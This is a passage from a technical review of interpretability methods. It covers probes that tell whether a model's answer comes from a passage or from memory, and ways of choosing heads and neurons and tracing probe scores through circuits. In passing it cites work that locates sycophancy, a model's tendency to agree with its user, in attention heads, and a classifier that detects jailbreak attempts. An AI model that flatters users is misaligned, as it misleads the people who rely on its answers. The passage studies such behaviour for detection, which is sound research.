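Activations depend on the prompt, so a probe may succeed by picking up differences in wording between the two classes. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both a constant guess of the most common class and a classifier trained on the text alone.

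How well a text classifier performs depends on the property. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier using only word and word-pair frequencies detected toxic text and jailbreak attempts with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98. (AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.) On sentiment, where a phrase like "not bad" misleads a word counter, its AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a method that used activations.

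*Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes on queries with deliberately misleading wording. The probes predicted which capabilities a query calls for, along three dimensions. On ordinary queries, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B got all three right 94% of the time, compared with 86% for the best text classifier. On 220 deceptive queries, the probe fell to 60% and the best text classifier to 39%. The probe's lead grew, but it also lost about a third of its accuracy, which suggests that it relied partly on wording too.

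For AttriWiki, Brink and colleagues trained one text classifier on word and word-pair frequencies and another on embeddings from DeBERTa, a separate language model. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.68. Contextual passages more often contained phrases such as "born in", while parametric ones tended to use broader vocabulary, such as the names of countries. Random guessing would score about 0.5, so the better text classifier gained about 0.17 over guessing, and the probe at the last entity token gained about 0.45. Simple cues in the wording could therefore explain a little under two fifths of the probe's gain. They may explain less, because the probe may not use the same cues.

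Differences in the text may also explain more of the probe's performance than the text-only score of 0.67 suggests, because the text classifiers were not strong. The DeBERTa version used only the first 128 tokens of a passage, and Brink and colleagues did not adapt DeBERTa to the task. More importantly, both classifiers received only the passage as input, while the probe reads activations at the answer. A program given both the passage and the answer could check whether the answer appears in the passage. On AttriWiki, this would separate the classes almost perfectly, because the answer is in every contextual passage and in no parametric one. A language model can represent that it is repeating a word, so the probe could be detecting repetition, which the text-only score does not rule out.

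### Transfer and decoys

Tests on other datasets address these doubts more directly. SQuAD pairs questions with passages that contain the answers. Brink and colleagues removed the questions that a model could answer without the passage, so the remaining answers should be contextual. WebQuestions has no passages, so its answers have to be parametric. The conflict benchmark uses the false-statement design, and its labels depend on which answer the model gave. The table shows how Layer-LR performed on all three without retraining, after it was trained on AttriWiki to read the first generated token. The last column gives the score of a probe built with the method from *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, at its best layer.

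| Model | SQuAD (accuracy) | WebQuestions (accuracy) | Conflict benchmark (macro-F1) | Conflict benchmark, older probe (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.977 | 0.955 | 0.771 | 0.640 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.918 | 0.996 | 0.806 | 0.745 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.793 | 0.757 |

A classifier that only checked for a passage would score 100% on the first two columns, because all the SQuAD prompts have a passage and none of the WebQuestions prompts do. To test for this shortcut, Brink and colleagues paired questions that the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages. The probe still labelled 92% of the answers parametric, so it was not just checking for a passage.

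Brink and colleagues tested whether the probes relied on repetition by using decoy passages that contained the correct answer word for word, but in an unrelated context. On Llama, accuracy fell to 0.724 for the linear probe, Layer-LR, and to 0.541, close to chance, for the larger Layer-MLP. Layer-MLP had gained a point on AttriWiki, apparently by relying more on repetition. Some of the errors on decoys may not be the probe's fault, because a model might really copy an answer from a passage that doesn't support it, and then "contextual" would be the right label. Brink and colleagues also did not check that every decoy passage was irrelevant.

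It is harder to rule out that the probe only detects whether the model already knew the fact. When the model knew the answer and the passage also supplied it, the probe classified 87.1% of answers as contextual. Brink and colleagues reject the familiarity explanation because a probe that only detected known facts would have classified these answers as parametric. But the test has no independent record of which source the model used, and a probe that detected repetition would give the same result. The 87.1% is therefore evidence about which source the model prefers only if one already trusts the probe.

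On the conflict benchmark, the best test of the objection to conflict-based labels, the AttriWiki probe beat the older probe on every model, although it was not trained on conflicts. The labels may not explain the difference, because the two probes also use different activations. The older probe reads one layer at the last token of the input, before the model has answered. The AttriWiki probe combines all layers at the first token of the answer, where the residual stream can already reflect whether that token matches a word in the prompt. Isolating the effect of the labels would require training both probes on the same activations.

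The benchmark also exposed gaps in the training data. AttriWiki has almost no facts about which company owns which product, and on 640 questions of this kind the probe for Qwen scored 0.633, while the older probe scored 0.762. On 2,928 questions about geography, which Wikipedia covers well, the probe for Qwen scored 0.812 and the older probe 0.754. The overall scores of about 0.8 are well below the 0.90 or more that the probe reached on AttriWiki.

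The label can still help spot likely mistakes. When a question required the model's memory and the passage was irrelevant, answers that the probe labelled contextual were up to 70% more likely to be wrong. When the answer was only in the passage, answers labelled parametric were about 30% more likely to be wrong. Many answers with the right label were also wrong, since a model can extract the wrong information from a passage or recall a fact incorrectly.

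### Following both signals through the layers

*Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, uses probes to track how context and memory interact as the model produces an answer, which a single label for the whole answer cannot show. An ordinary probe detects only the property it was trained on, so one trained to recognise "boxer" cannot find "Lima". The paper's entity-aware probe marks the entity of interest with special tokens and trains a small adjustment to the model's weights, a rank-8 LoRA update, to process the markers. The experimenter can then test whether the hidden states at any given layer contain information about "firefighter", and run the same test for "boxer".

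When the prompt and the weights supported different answers, traces of both persisted across the layers. When they supported the same answer, their signals gradually added up, and the size of the total determined their influence on the output. On the Tyson prompt, this would mean that information about "boxer" is still in the stream when the model answers "firefighter", and a probe that finds it there has not found the source of the answer. A source probe would have to compare the strength of the two signals. Brink and colleagues cite this result as a reason to expect that such a comparison is possible.

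The entity-aware probe is more powerful than a linear one, which makes its results harder to interpret. Its adjusted weights can do some computation, so part of its results may come from the probe rather than the language model. Control tasks, which train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels, are one way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself.

The paper also reports that distinct sets of attention heads move contextual and parametric knowledge between tokens, and that heads compete only with others of the same type. But Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the most influential heads contribute to both kinds of knowledge at once. The two results may be compatible if most heads specialise and a few influential ones do not, or if a head that carries information from one source can also support the other source's answer. Either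 way, a probe's two labels may not correspond to two separate groups of heads.

The AttriWiki probe reads the residual stream, not the outputs of individual heads, so it cannot identify which heads carry the evidence. Its layer weights only narrow the evidence down to a range of layers, each with dozens of heads. Kahardipraja and colleagues sort individual heads into contextual and parametric ones. A probe that reads heads separately can identify which of them carry the evidence, but not whether the model relies on it. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026), which predicts from a model's hidden state whether the model is about to need stored information, describes its claims as "predictive rather than causal", and the same is true of claims based on the source probe.

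## Choosing heads and neurons by what a probe reads

Researchers train probes on the outputs of individual heads or neurons, then rank those components by the probes' accuracy or learned weights. There are three common rules for doing this.

The simplest is to train a separate probe for each head:

1. Run the model on labelled prompts and record every head's output at a fixed token position.
2. Train one linear probe per head, using only that head's output.
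3. Measure each probe's accuracy on held-out prompts and keep the K heads with the highest accuracy.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) used such probes to look for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, and found the signal in a few heads in the middle layers. Researchers choose heads the same way for inference-time intervention, a method of steering a model's output.

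Testing so many probes makes some of them look good by luck. If none of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B carried information about the label, and the experimenter tested each probe on 200 prompts, the best probe would still be right about 61% of the time. The experimenter therefore has to measure the chosen heads again on prompts not used to choose them.

Another rule uses one probe for all heads at once:

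1. Join the outputs of all heads, or one number computed from each, into a single long vector per prompt.
2. Rescale the entries to the same spread, since otherwise a head with small values would need a large weight just to be heard.
3. Train one linear probe on the vector and keep the K heads with the largest weights, ignoring their signs.

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, trained a joint probe of this kind on attention weights. For each head they computed

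lookback ratio = attention per prompt token / (attention per prompt token + attention per newly generated token)

The probe used the 1,024 ratios from LLaMA-2-7B to predict whether a stretch of generated text was faithful to the prompt. When trained on question answering and tested on summaries, it had an AUROC of 0.853. Retraining it on only the heads with the largest weights gave 0.712 with ten heads, 0.823 with 50 and 0.828 with 100, so a short list would have left out much of the evidence. Some heads had positive weights, meaning that more attention to the prompt went with more faithful text, and others had negative weights. Neither group alone did as well as a mixture of the same size.

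The remaining rule limits the probe to k neurons:

1. Score each neuron by the difference between its average activations in the two classes, and discard the low scorers.
2. Search the rest for the k neurons that best predict the label together.
3. Train a new probe on those k neurons and test it on held-out data.

### Sparse probing

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, developed this last rule, which they called sparse probing. The search is the difficult step, because there are more than 1.4 billion ways to choose three neurons out of 2,048. For small k, they used an optimisation algorithm that can find a provably optimal set. For larger k, they trained a series of probes, each new one using only the neurons with the largest weights in the previous probe.

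"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" searched for over 100 features in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Using probes that read only one neuron each, it found neurons that respond almost only to French text or to code in the programming language Go. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", but one neuron in the model with a billion parameters activates on it only in Go.

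Ablation showed that similar neurons can differ greatly in importance. Zeroing a single French neuron in the smallest model raised its prediction loss on French text by 8%, with almost no effect on other languages. Zeroing one neuron in the largest model raised the loss by only 0.2%. The largest model has about 524,000 neurons and the smallest about 12,000, so other neurons in the largest model may perform much of the same function.

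The label an experimenter gives a neuron can also be too narrow. When Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to particular kinds of athlete, they found some that respond to almost any word connected with a sport. The supposed hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. Another neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but more than half of its activations came from section headings, which were too rare in the test data to lower the score much. A sparse probe for "boxer" could return a neuron for boxing, or for something boxers in the dataset happen to share.

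Some features have no dedicated neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that each respond to "social security" and to many unrelated phrases. The sum of the three neurons' activations separates "social security" from other text almost perfectly. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) later applied the same kind of selection to sparse autoencoder features. It chooses the k features whose average activations differ most between the classes and trains a linear probe on them.

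### Circuit probing

*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) proposed a method that looks for the weights that compute a property, rather than the activations that reveal it. The experimenter first names a variable the model might compute, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The method then trains a mask that switches individual neurons in one attention or MLP block on or off, while the model's weights stay frozen. The loss is low if the block's remaining output points in similar directions for sentences with the same value of the variable, and in different directions for sentences with different values. A penalty on the number of neurons keeps the selection small.

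The experimenter checks the selected neurons in two ways. The first is to pick one example output for each value of the variable and label new outputs by the nearest example. This classifier is deliberately weak, so it succeeds only if the selected neurons already separate the values. The second is to ablate the neurons and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Lepori and colleagues tested the method on a small transformer that computes the remainder when a² + b is divided by 113. This calculation does not require b², but a linear probe decoded it with 100% accuracy. The residual stream contains information about the value of b, from which the probe could learn the square for each of the 113 possible values. Circuit probing reached only 54.9%, where chance was 50%.

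However, ablating the neurons that the mask had selected for b² still destroyed the model's performance. Lepori and colleagues point out that the search had failed to isolate a computation of b², so what those neurons did was unknown. If ablating neurons damages performance, then the neurons matter, but they may not compute the variable the experimenter had in mind.

Ablation gives better evidence when the damage is more specific. In a model trained on two tasks that share one variable, ablating the neurons for the shared variable reduced accuracy on both tasks to about 4%. Ablating the neurons for a variable that only one task needs reduced accuracy to 3.2% on that task and 28.1% on the other.

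In GPT-2 Small, the method found neurons in the attention block of layer 6 that track whether the subject is singular or plural. Ablating them made the model worse at choosing between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "the keys to the cabinet", while ablating random sets of the same size did not. In GPT-2 Medium, Lepori and colleagues found a circuit for pronouns such as "themselves" but none for verbs. They caution that the method can't yet show that a model does not compute a variable.

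*Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) later applied the method to another small model, a two-layer transformer trained on moral dilemmas. The selected neurons in one MLP indicated with about 95% accuracy which outcome the model's own scoring favoured.

Circuit probing would be awkward for source attribution. A head that copies "firefighter" on one prompt and "Lima" on another writes very different vectors, even though the source is the prompt both times. The search favors outputs that cluster by source, so it might miss the heads that do the copying. It also examines one block at a time, but a retrieval circuit spans many layers.

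### Where the rankings go wrong

Learned weights can be misleading when heads are redundant. Suppose m heads carry the same signal and the probe needs a total weight of c on it. The penalty λ‖w‖² is smallest when each head gets c/m. Ten such heads with a total weight of 2 would get 0.2 each and rank below a single head with a weight of 0.5, although their combined weight is four times as large.

Penalising the absolute values of the weights instead doesn't solve the problem. The penalty is then the same however the weight is split between the heads, so one copy may get all of it. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) combined the two penalties to balance a few specialised neurons against many that share the information. The search for a sparse probe leaves out a second copy because it adds nothing to the prediction. Gurnee and colleagues recommend removing the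 neurons found so far and searching again.

Separate probes for each head have the opposite problem, since ten copies of one head would all score well and could fill the list. The scores may also be too close for the ranking to mean much. *HalluTracer* (2026) trained a probe on every head to predict whether a model's answer would be truthful, and found that AUROC varied little from head to head. The paper interprets this as a sign that several heads share the information.

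When heads are strongly correlated, small changes in the training data can make them swap ranks. *HydraHead* (2026) reports that backup heads make individual ranks noisy even if the selected set is stable. Rankings based on ablation can have this problem too. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* had models copy a domain name or an IP address from a record in the prompt. A search that began by ablating heads one at a time chose 20 heads, and only three to five of them were also chosen by a search that ablated heads jointly, though ablating either set did about the same damage.

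A large weight does not even show that a head carries the signal. Neuroscientists face this problem with brain scans, and *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014) is the standard treatment of it. A later imaging study, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, gives a simple example, which works equally well for heads. Suppose that the output of head A is the signal minus some noise, and that of head B is only the noise:

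A = signal − noise, B = noise, so A + B = signal

The ideal probe gives both heads a weight of 1, though B alone contains no information about the signal. Ranking heads by the covariance between their output and the probe's prediction fixes this, because that covariance is zero for B.

A probe's accuracy also doesn't show that its ranking of neurons is good. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) compared three rankings of neurons for grammatical properties such as tense and number. One used the weights of a linear probe. Another added neurons one by one according to the accuracy of a probe that assumes bell-shaped distributions. The third used the difference between class averages, without a probe. In some cases, a probe given the worst-ranked neurons was more accurate than a different probe given its own best-ranked ones. When Antverg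 and Belinkov altered the selected neurons and measured the effect on the model's predictions, the ranking without a probe was the best at picking neurons that the model used.

Probe accuracy also doesn't measure a head's effect on the output. A head might separate contextual from parametric answers perfectly along a direction that no later component reads and that has no effect on the logits of "firefighter" and "boxer". It would rank first even though ablating it would change nothing. Rescaling each head's output before training, as *HalluTracer* does, also removes any advantage for heads that write larger vectors. A copying head, whose output changes with every answer, may have no single direction that means "from the prompt". It could then rank below a head that only signals that a passage is present.

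*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* ranked neurons, here the output dimensions of the selected heads, both by how much ablating them reduced the probability of the right answer and by how much their activations revealed about the label. The same dimension came first in both rankings in only one of five models. In Qwen3-8B, a probe on the whole selected head had an AUROC of 1.000, but a probe on the dimension with the largest ablation effect reached 0.665. On records from a new source, the probes on whole heads stayed at 0.971 or above, while those on single dimensions fell below chance in three models.

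Choosing heads by ablation doesn't guarantee a good probe either. In every model, a probe on the 20 heads selected by their causal effects had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out data. But it also gave a positive result every time the prompt asked for an IP address and contained no record, so it was responding to the wording of the question. Discarding heads that reacted to network vocabulary alone eliminated these errors in the three Qwen models but not in the two Gemma models.

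### Choosing heads by relevance

Kahardipraja and colleagues selected their heads before training any probe. They used relevance propagation, which works backwards from an answer's logit and assigns each component a share of it. A positive share means the component raised the logit. The share includes effects that pass through later components, which a direct contribution leaves out.

They compared two conditions. With a passage that contradicts the model's memory, they measured each head's relevance to the answer from the passage, for example "firefighter". Without a passage, they measured its relevance to the answer from memory, "boxer". Only positive relevance counted, and each head's score was

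difference = average relevance with the passage − average relevance without it

The 100 highest-scoring heads were the "in-context heads" and the 100 lowest-scoring were the "parametric heads". The study covered Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, where 100 heads are roughly 10–15% of each model's heads.

To test the selection, Kahardipraja and colleagues ablated in-context heads while the model answered with a passage, and parametric heads while it answered without one. They measured recall, here the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's answer. In Llama, ablating 20 heads reduced recall by 14–64%, depending on the dataset and the condition, and ablating 100 reduced it by 44–69%. Ablating random heads had almost no effect. Ablating the selected heads also reduced recall on a second dataset, which was not used to select them. Ablating 20 in-context heads reduced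 recall about as much as ablating 100 heads chosen by attention alone, following the method of Wu and colleagues.

The two groups were not fully independent. Ablating parametric heads slightly improved answers from passages that contradicted the model's memory, presumably because the remembered answer, "boxer", no longer interfered with the passage's answer, "firefighter". But ablating in-context heads also made the model worse at answering from memory when there was no passage.

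Kahardipraja and colleagues suspected that some in-context heads process the question, so they divided each head's relevance among the tokens it attended to. They called the heads with the most relevance on the question "task heads" and those with the most on the answer in the passage "retrieval heads". Relevance on the question peaked in the middle layers, and relevance on the answer peaked in later ones.

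They tested each group by making its heads do their supposed job in an unrelated prompt:

| Heads | Intervention | Recall | Recall with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Insert their outputs from a prompt with a question into a biography without one | 88–95% | 8–18% |
| Parametric | Insert their outputs from a sentence about one person into a question about another | 35–44% | 7–13% |
| Retrieval | Force them to attend to a poem title hidden in a biography | 87–97% | 4–16% |

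Kahardipraja and colleagues inserted the task heads' outputs from a question about education into the models as they processed a biography of Tim Berners-Lee. The biography ended without a question, but the models answered that he had studied at The Queen's College. The parametric heads carried facts about a person beyond the one the sentence called for. For example, the researchers took these heads' outputs from the unfinished sentence "Enissa Amani was educated at" and inserted them into a question about John von Neumann's occupation. Gemma answered that he was a comedian, which is Amani's occupation. For both groups of heads, they usually multiplied the outputs by two or three before inserting them. For the task heads, smaller factors failed to change the answer and larger ones made the text incoherent.

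The list of in-context heads omitted some important task heads. When Kahardipraja and colleagues used only the task heads on that list, Gemma's recall on questions about birth dates fell from 99% to 22%.

For the forced-copying test, they inserted titles such as "The Road Not Taken" at random places in biographies. They then raised the retrieval heads' attention scores for the title so much that the heads attended to almost nothing else. The models' recall of the title was on average 83 percentage points higher than when random heads got the same treatment. The high recall is partly by design, because they used the smallest number of heads that gave about 90% on a development set (40 in Llama and Mistral, 30 in Gemma). The comparison with random heads is more informative, and indicates that the retrieval heads' value and output matrices can copy whatever the heads attend to. It does not test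 whether the heads attend to the right word on an ordinary prompt, since the experimenters set the attention themselves. Because retrieval heads are mostly in later layers, random heads from those layers would make the strictest control.

### A probe on the retrieval heads

Only then did Kahardipraja and colleagues train a linear probe, to identify whether a candidate answer came from the passage or from memory. They first applied the logit lens to each retrieval head's output at the last token, which gave one number for how strongly the head promotes the candidate. The probe's score is a weighted sum of these numbers:

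score(t) = Σₕ w(h) · L(h, t)

Here L(h, t) is the logit-lens value of head h for token t, and w(h) is the head's learned weight. A copying head writes a different vector for every answer, but using logit-lens values avoids this difficulty because the candidate token gets a high value whether the head promotes "firefighter" or "Lima".

The optimiser chose the weights so that the score would be as close as possible to 1 for the answer from the passage and 0 for the answer from memory. An invented example with three heads shows how the score works:

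| Head | Weight | Value for "firefighter" | Weighted value | Value for "boxer" | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 12 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.03 | 8 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.03 |
| C | −0.02 | 4 | −0.08 | 6 | −0.12 |
| Score | | | 0.76 | | 0.01 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies "firefighter" as contextual and "boxer" as parametric. Head C has a negative weight even though it promotes "firefighter", because it promotes "boxer" more. The sign of a weight therefore does not show whether a head promotes or suppresses the answer from the passage.

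The probe can also locate the answer in the prompt. Each position gets a total, which is the sum of every head's weighted value multiplied by its attention to that position. The position with the highest total is the predicted source. Suppose that heads A, B and C have weighted values of 0.60, 0.24 and −0.08, and that they give "firefighter" 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1 of their attention and "paramedic" 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The total for "firefighter" is then 0.60 × 0.7 + 0.24 × 0.5 − 0.08 × 0.1, or about 0.53, and the total for "paramedic" is about 0.08.

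The probe's AUROC was 95% for Llama, 98% for Mistral and 94% for Gemma. It located the source token 97%, 96% and 84% of the time. A plain average of the heads' attention did about 10% worse, so weighting the heads helped. Relevance propagation located the token more often than the probe, in 96–99% of cases, but it needs an extra backward pass.

Kahardipraja and colleagues kept only prompts for which both answers were among the model's ten most probable tokens, so they could compare the two on identical inputs. This avoids a weakness of other source probes, because the probe could not succeed by recognising a topic or a type of prompt. But the label belongs to the candidate token, so a high score for "firefighter" does not mean that the model will choose it over "boxer". As on AttriWiki, searching the passage for the word would also separate most of these candidates.

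The logit-lens values also don't measure how much each head contributes to the logit, because Kahardipraja and colleagues apply layer normalisation to each head's output separately. This brings weak and strong outputs to the same scale, so a head that barely affects the residual stream can have as high a value as one that largely determines the answer.

The 30 or 40 heads were chosen by relevance before the probe was trained. The probe only weighs heads within that group, so its high AUROC does not show that it could have found them. One could test this by training the probe on the logit-lens values of all 1,024 heads in Llama and checking whether the largest weights fall on the same 40.

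## Tracing the computation behind a probe's score

"Probe-based circuit" can also mean the computation that produces a probe's score. Researchers trace this computation backwards from the score to learn how the evidence reached the heads that the probe reads, since identifying those heads does not show this.

### One step back, to heads and tokens

The first step is easy for a linear probe on head outputs. Its score is a sum with one share for each head, and each head's output is itself a sum over the positions it attends to. The score therefore splits exactly:

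score = b + Σₕ Σⱼ aₕ(i, j) · wₕ · Oₕ · Vₕ · xₕ(j)

Here wₕ is the part of the probe's weight vector that applies to head h. Gema and colleagues do the same calculation for an answer's logit, with a row of the unembedding matrix in place of wₕ.

In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) applied this to probes that identify the relation between two things in a text, such as a bridge and the river it crosses. The prompt contains a passage with blanks for both names, and the model has to write it out with the blanks filled in. The probe reads the heads' outputs just before the model generates the second name. This probe has a separate set of weights for each relation, so the calculation uses the predicted relation's weights minus a weighted average of the other relations' weights. Popovič and Färber call a head's share its HeadScore and a token's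 share its TokenScore.

With five relations to choose from and five training examples of each, probes on separate head outputs were right 90–91% of the time, against 75–87% for probes on the combined attention output. With one training example of each relation, the separate-head probes were right 38–43% of the time, against 59–66% for the combined-output probes. Reading heads separately seems to help only when the probe has enough data.

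On a harder task with 16 relations, F1 scores for Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 40% for "part of" to 99% for "constellation". The probes were more precise on relations for which a few heads accounted for most of the probe's score. Popovič and Färber suggest that, when labelled test data are scarce, this concentration could indicate how well a probe works. They stress that the scores explain the probe's decision, not the language model's computation.

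TokenScore can help check for word-level shortcuts. On a passage about a bridge, the word "crosses" got a high score, but so did "bridge", which often accompanies the relation without stating it. Popovič and Färber therefore measured how characteristic each word was of each relation in the training examples, then compared these values with the TokenScores on new passages. The average rank correlation was only about 0.1. In 5–8% of the probe's errors, the scores closely fitted a shortcut, meaning the correlation was at least 0.3 and at least half of the positive TokenScore fell on characteristic words.

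They conclude that word cues contribute to the probe's decisions but are not the main basis for them. The evidence is stronger for errors than for correct answers, because a probe can also reach the right answer through a shortcut. Characteristic words received nearly half of the positive TokenScore overall, and five examples per relation are too few to identify every useful cue.

A TokenScore also identifies a position, not necessarily the word there. By layer 20, the residual stream at "crosses" can contain information that earlier heads moved from elsewhere in the passage. Finding the source of that information requires tracing the computation through the earlier layers.

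### Back through the earlier layers

MLPs are the main obstacle to going further back. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain that an interpretable feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A circuit of neurons can therefore become too large to analyse, so they replace each MLP with a transcoder:

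MLP(x) ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ + b

The number fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i, and dᵢ is the vector that the feature adds to the stream. Palit and colleagues use such features in Concept-Targeted Attribution, which works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe at every layer, on the residual stream at the last token. The probe direction is the difference between the two classes' average activations, scaled to unit length.
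2. Choose the layer at which the average score of positive examples rises most steeply, provided accuracy there is close to its peak. The most accurate layer could be a poor choice, because the stream may only be preserving what earlier layers wrote.
3. Replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones.
4. Run the model on one prompt and hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values they take on it. The paths between features are then linear.
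5. Starting from the probe score, calculate how much each feature contributed, directly or through later features. Keep the features that together account for 80% of the effect.
6. Build a second graph in the same way for the logit of the next token, and compare the two.

To illustrate the arithmetic of step 5 with invented numbers, suppose feature A has an activation of 3, and the dot product of its output vector with the probe direction is 0.5. A then contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the score. If an earlier feature B supplied 2 of A's 3 units of activation, B contributed 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the score through A.

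Step 4 leaves out the features' effects on attention patterns, an omission that would be especially serious for retrieval. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes this limitation in the next-token graphs it builds the same way. On the Tyson prompt, a graph could show that information from "firefighter" reached the last position, but not what made a head attend to "firefighter".

Using gradients to trace effects through the attention weights would not fully solve this. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) warns that gradients tend to underestimate the effect of ablating an earlier component when a head's softmax is saturated. The softmax is saturated when the head puts nearly all its attention on one token, so small changes to the head's input barely alter the weights. A retrieval head that has found its answer may well be in this state.

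Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this on a small model whose true circuit was known. The transcoder reproduced the model's behaviour but represented a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations. The paper attributes this to the training penalty that keeps the number of active features low, and reports preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

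This matters for Palit and colleagues' toxicity results, in which two features in the first layer explained much of the probe score in Gemma-2-2B. The model may detect toxicity from individual words that early, or the transcoder may have skipped some intermediate steps.

The graphs can still show what a probe relies on. In the sentiment graphs, the most informative feature was active on 87 of 100 film reviews, about equally strongly on positive and negative ones, so it seems to respond to the genre. One feature in the reasoning graphs responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", which suggests that the reasoning probe partly detects a type of question. A graph for a source probe might similarly show that the probe relies on repetition. But feature labels are uncertain. Palit and colleagues elsewhere describe the film-review feature as responding to expletives and slurs.

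They also used 35 measures of a graph's structure, such as its density, to predict how accurate the probe at a given layer would be. In Gemma-2-2B, predicted and actual accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.91. This test may have been too easy, because adjacent layers often have nearly identical graphs, and one could be in the training data while the other was in the test data. But the method also worked for sentiment and reasoning when trained only on other concepts, with correlations of at least 0.93. In Llama-3.2-1B, correlations on new concepts ranged from −0.74 to 0.48.

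### Ablating features from each graph

To test whether the two graphs represent different mechanisms, Palit and colleagues sorted the features by whether they appeared only in the probe's graph, only in the token's graph, or in both. They ablated each group separately on 50 prompts per concept. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B. Each cell lists the change in the probe score, followed by how often the model's most probable next token changed.

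| Concept (normal probe score) | Only in the probe's graph | Only in the token's graph | In both graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (102.5) | −61.2; 0% | −0.7; 100% | −66.0; 38% |
| Sentiment (28.3) | −40.4; 0% | +0.4; 100% | −27.7; 30% |
| Reasoning (−21.4) | +5.1; 0% | +0.5; 92% | +10.2; 17% |
| Truthfulness (41.9) | −12.0; 25% | 0.0; 100% | −38.9; 67% |

The reasoning probe gave all the test prompts negative scores, so an increase in its score means a weaker signal. For every concept except truthfulness, ablating the features behind the probe's score weakened the signal without ever changing the token. Ablating the features behind the token nearly always changed the token but barely changed the probe's score. Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and generating a token rely on separable circuits.

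Part of this separation follows from how they sorted the features. The probe-only group contains features that the calculation gave a large share of the probe score but not of the token's logit. If the calculation is roughly right, ablating the group must lower the score and should seldom change the token. The experiment is therefore a useful check on the calculation, which could have been wrong because of the fixed attention weights or the transcoder's errors. It is weaker evidence that the model has two mechanisms, because this sorting would produce some separation even if a single mechanism produced both the score and the token.

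Layer depth may also contribute. Features in layers after the probe's layer cannot affect its score. The truthfulness probe reads layer 14 of 26, so any features from later layers in the token's graph would automatically be in the token-only group. The experiment also lacked a matched random control. The token-only groups had about 300 to 540 features, roughly two to four times as many as the probe-only groups, and ablating that many random features might also change the token on some prompts.

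The features in both graphs are more informative, because the sorting does not determine their number. In Gemma-2-2B, they made up 46–60% of the probe's graph, based on average group sizes. For three of the four concepts, ablating them changed the probe score more than ablating the probe-only group did. For truthfulness, ablating them changed the score more than three times as much, and it changed the token on two thirds of the prompts. The circuits therefore overlap substantially, although Palit and colleagues call them "causally non-overlapping" in their conclusion.

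Truthfulness is also an exception to the pattern for probe-only features. Ablating these features changed the token on 25% of prompts, although none of them was in the token's graph. They may have affected the token through attention patterns, which the graph omits, or through many effects that were each too small to include.

The results for Llama-3.2-1B were less regular. Ablating the token-only features changed the token on every prompt and ablating the probe-only features never did, but the probe scores sometimes changed in unexpected ways:

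- For toxicity, ablating the shared features raised the score from 0.43 to 0.67 instead of lowering it.
- For sentiment, ablating the probe-only features moved the score from −0.47 to 2.40. Palit and colleagues describe this as a reduction in magnitude, but the score ended up about five times as far from zero, on the other side.
- For truthfulness, ablating the probe-only features had almost no effect on the score. The probe was right only 55% of the time and had just 11 or so features of its own, so there was little to trace.

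Neuropsychologists have long debated what a double dissociation of this kind proves. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes one brain-damaged patient who could read all regular and invented words but only 47% of irregular ones, and another who could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Separate brain modules for known words and for spelling rules would explain both patients, but Bullinaria points out that we can't generally infer separate modules from a double dissociation, because damage to systems without them, including ones with overlapping processing regions, can produce one too. The two graphs share features, so overlap is a plausible explanation in the language models as well.

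The experiment's four concepts did not include the source of an answer. A source probe's graph might share more features with the next token's graph than the toxicity probe's did, because a source label describes how the model arrived at that token, whereas a text can be toxic whatever the next token is.

### A probe for whether the model knows the answer

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether a probe that predicts if a model will answer correctly depends on the same parts of the model as the answer itself. They had each model answer every question 32 times, then trained a linear probe to predict the proportion of correct answers from the last layer's output at the end of the question, before the model answered. They studied eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, mostly on questions that required recalling facts without a passage to consult.

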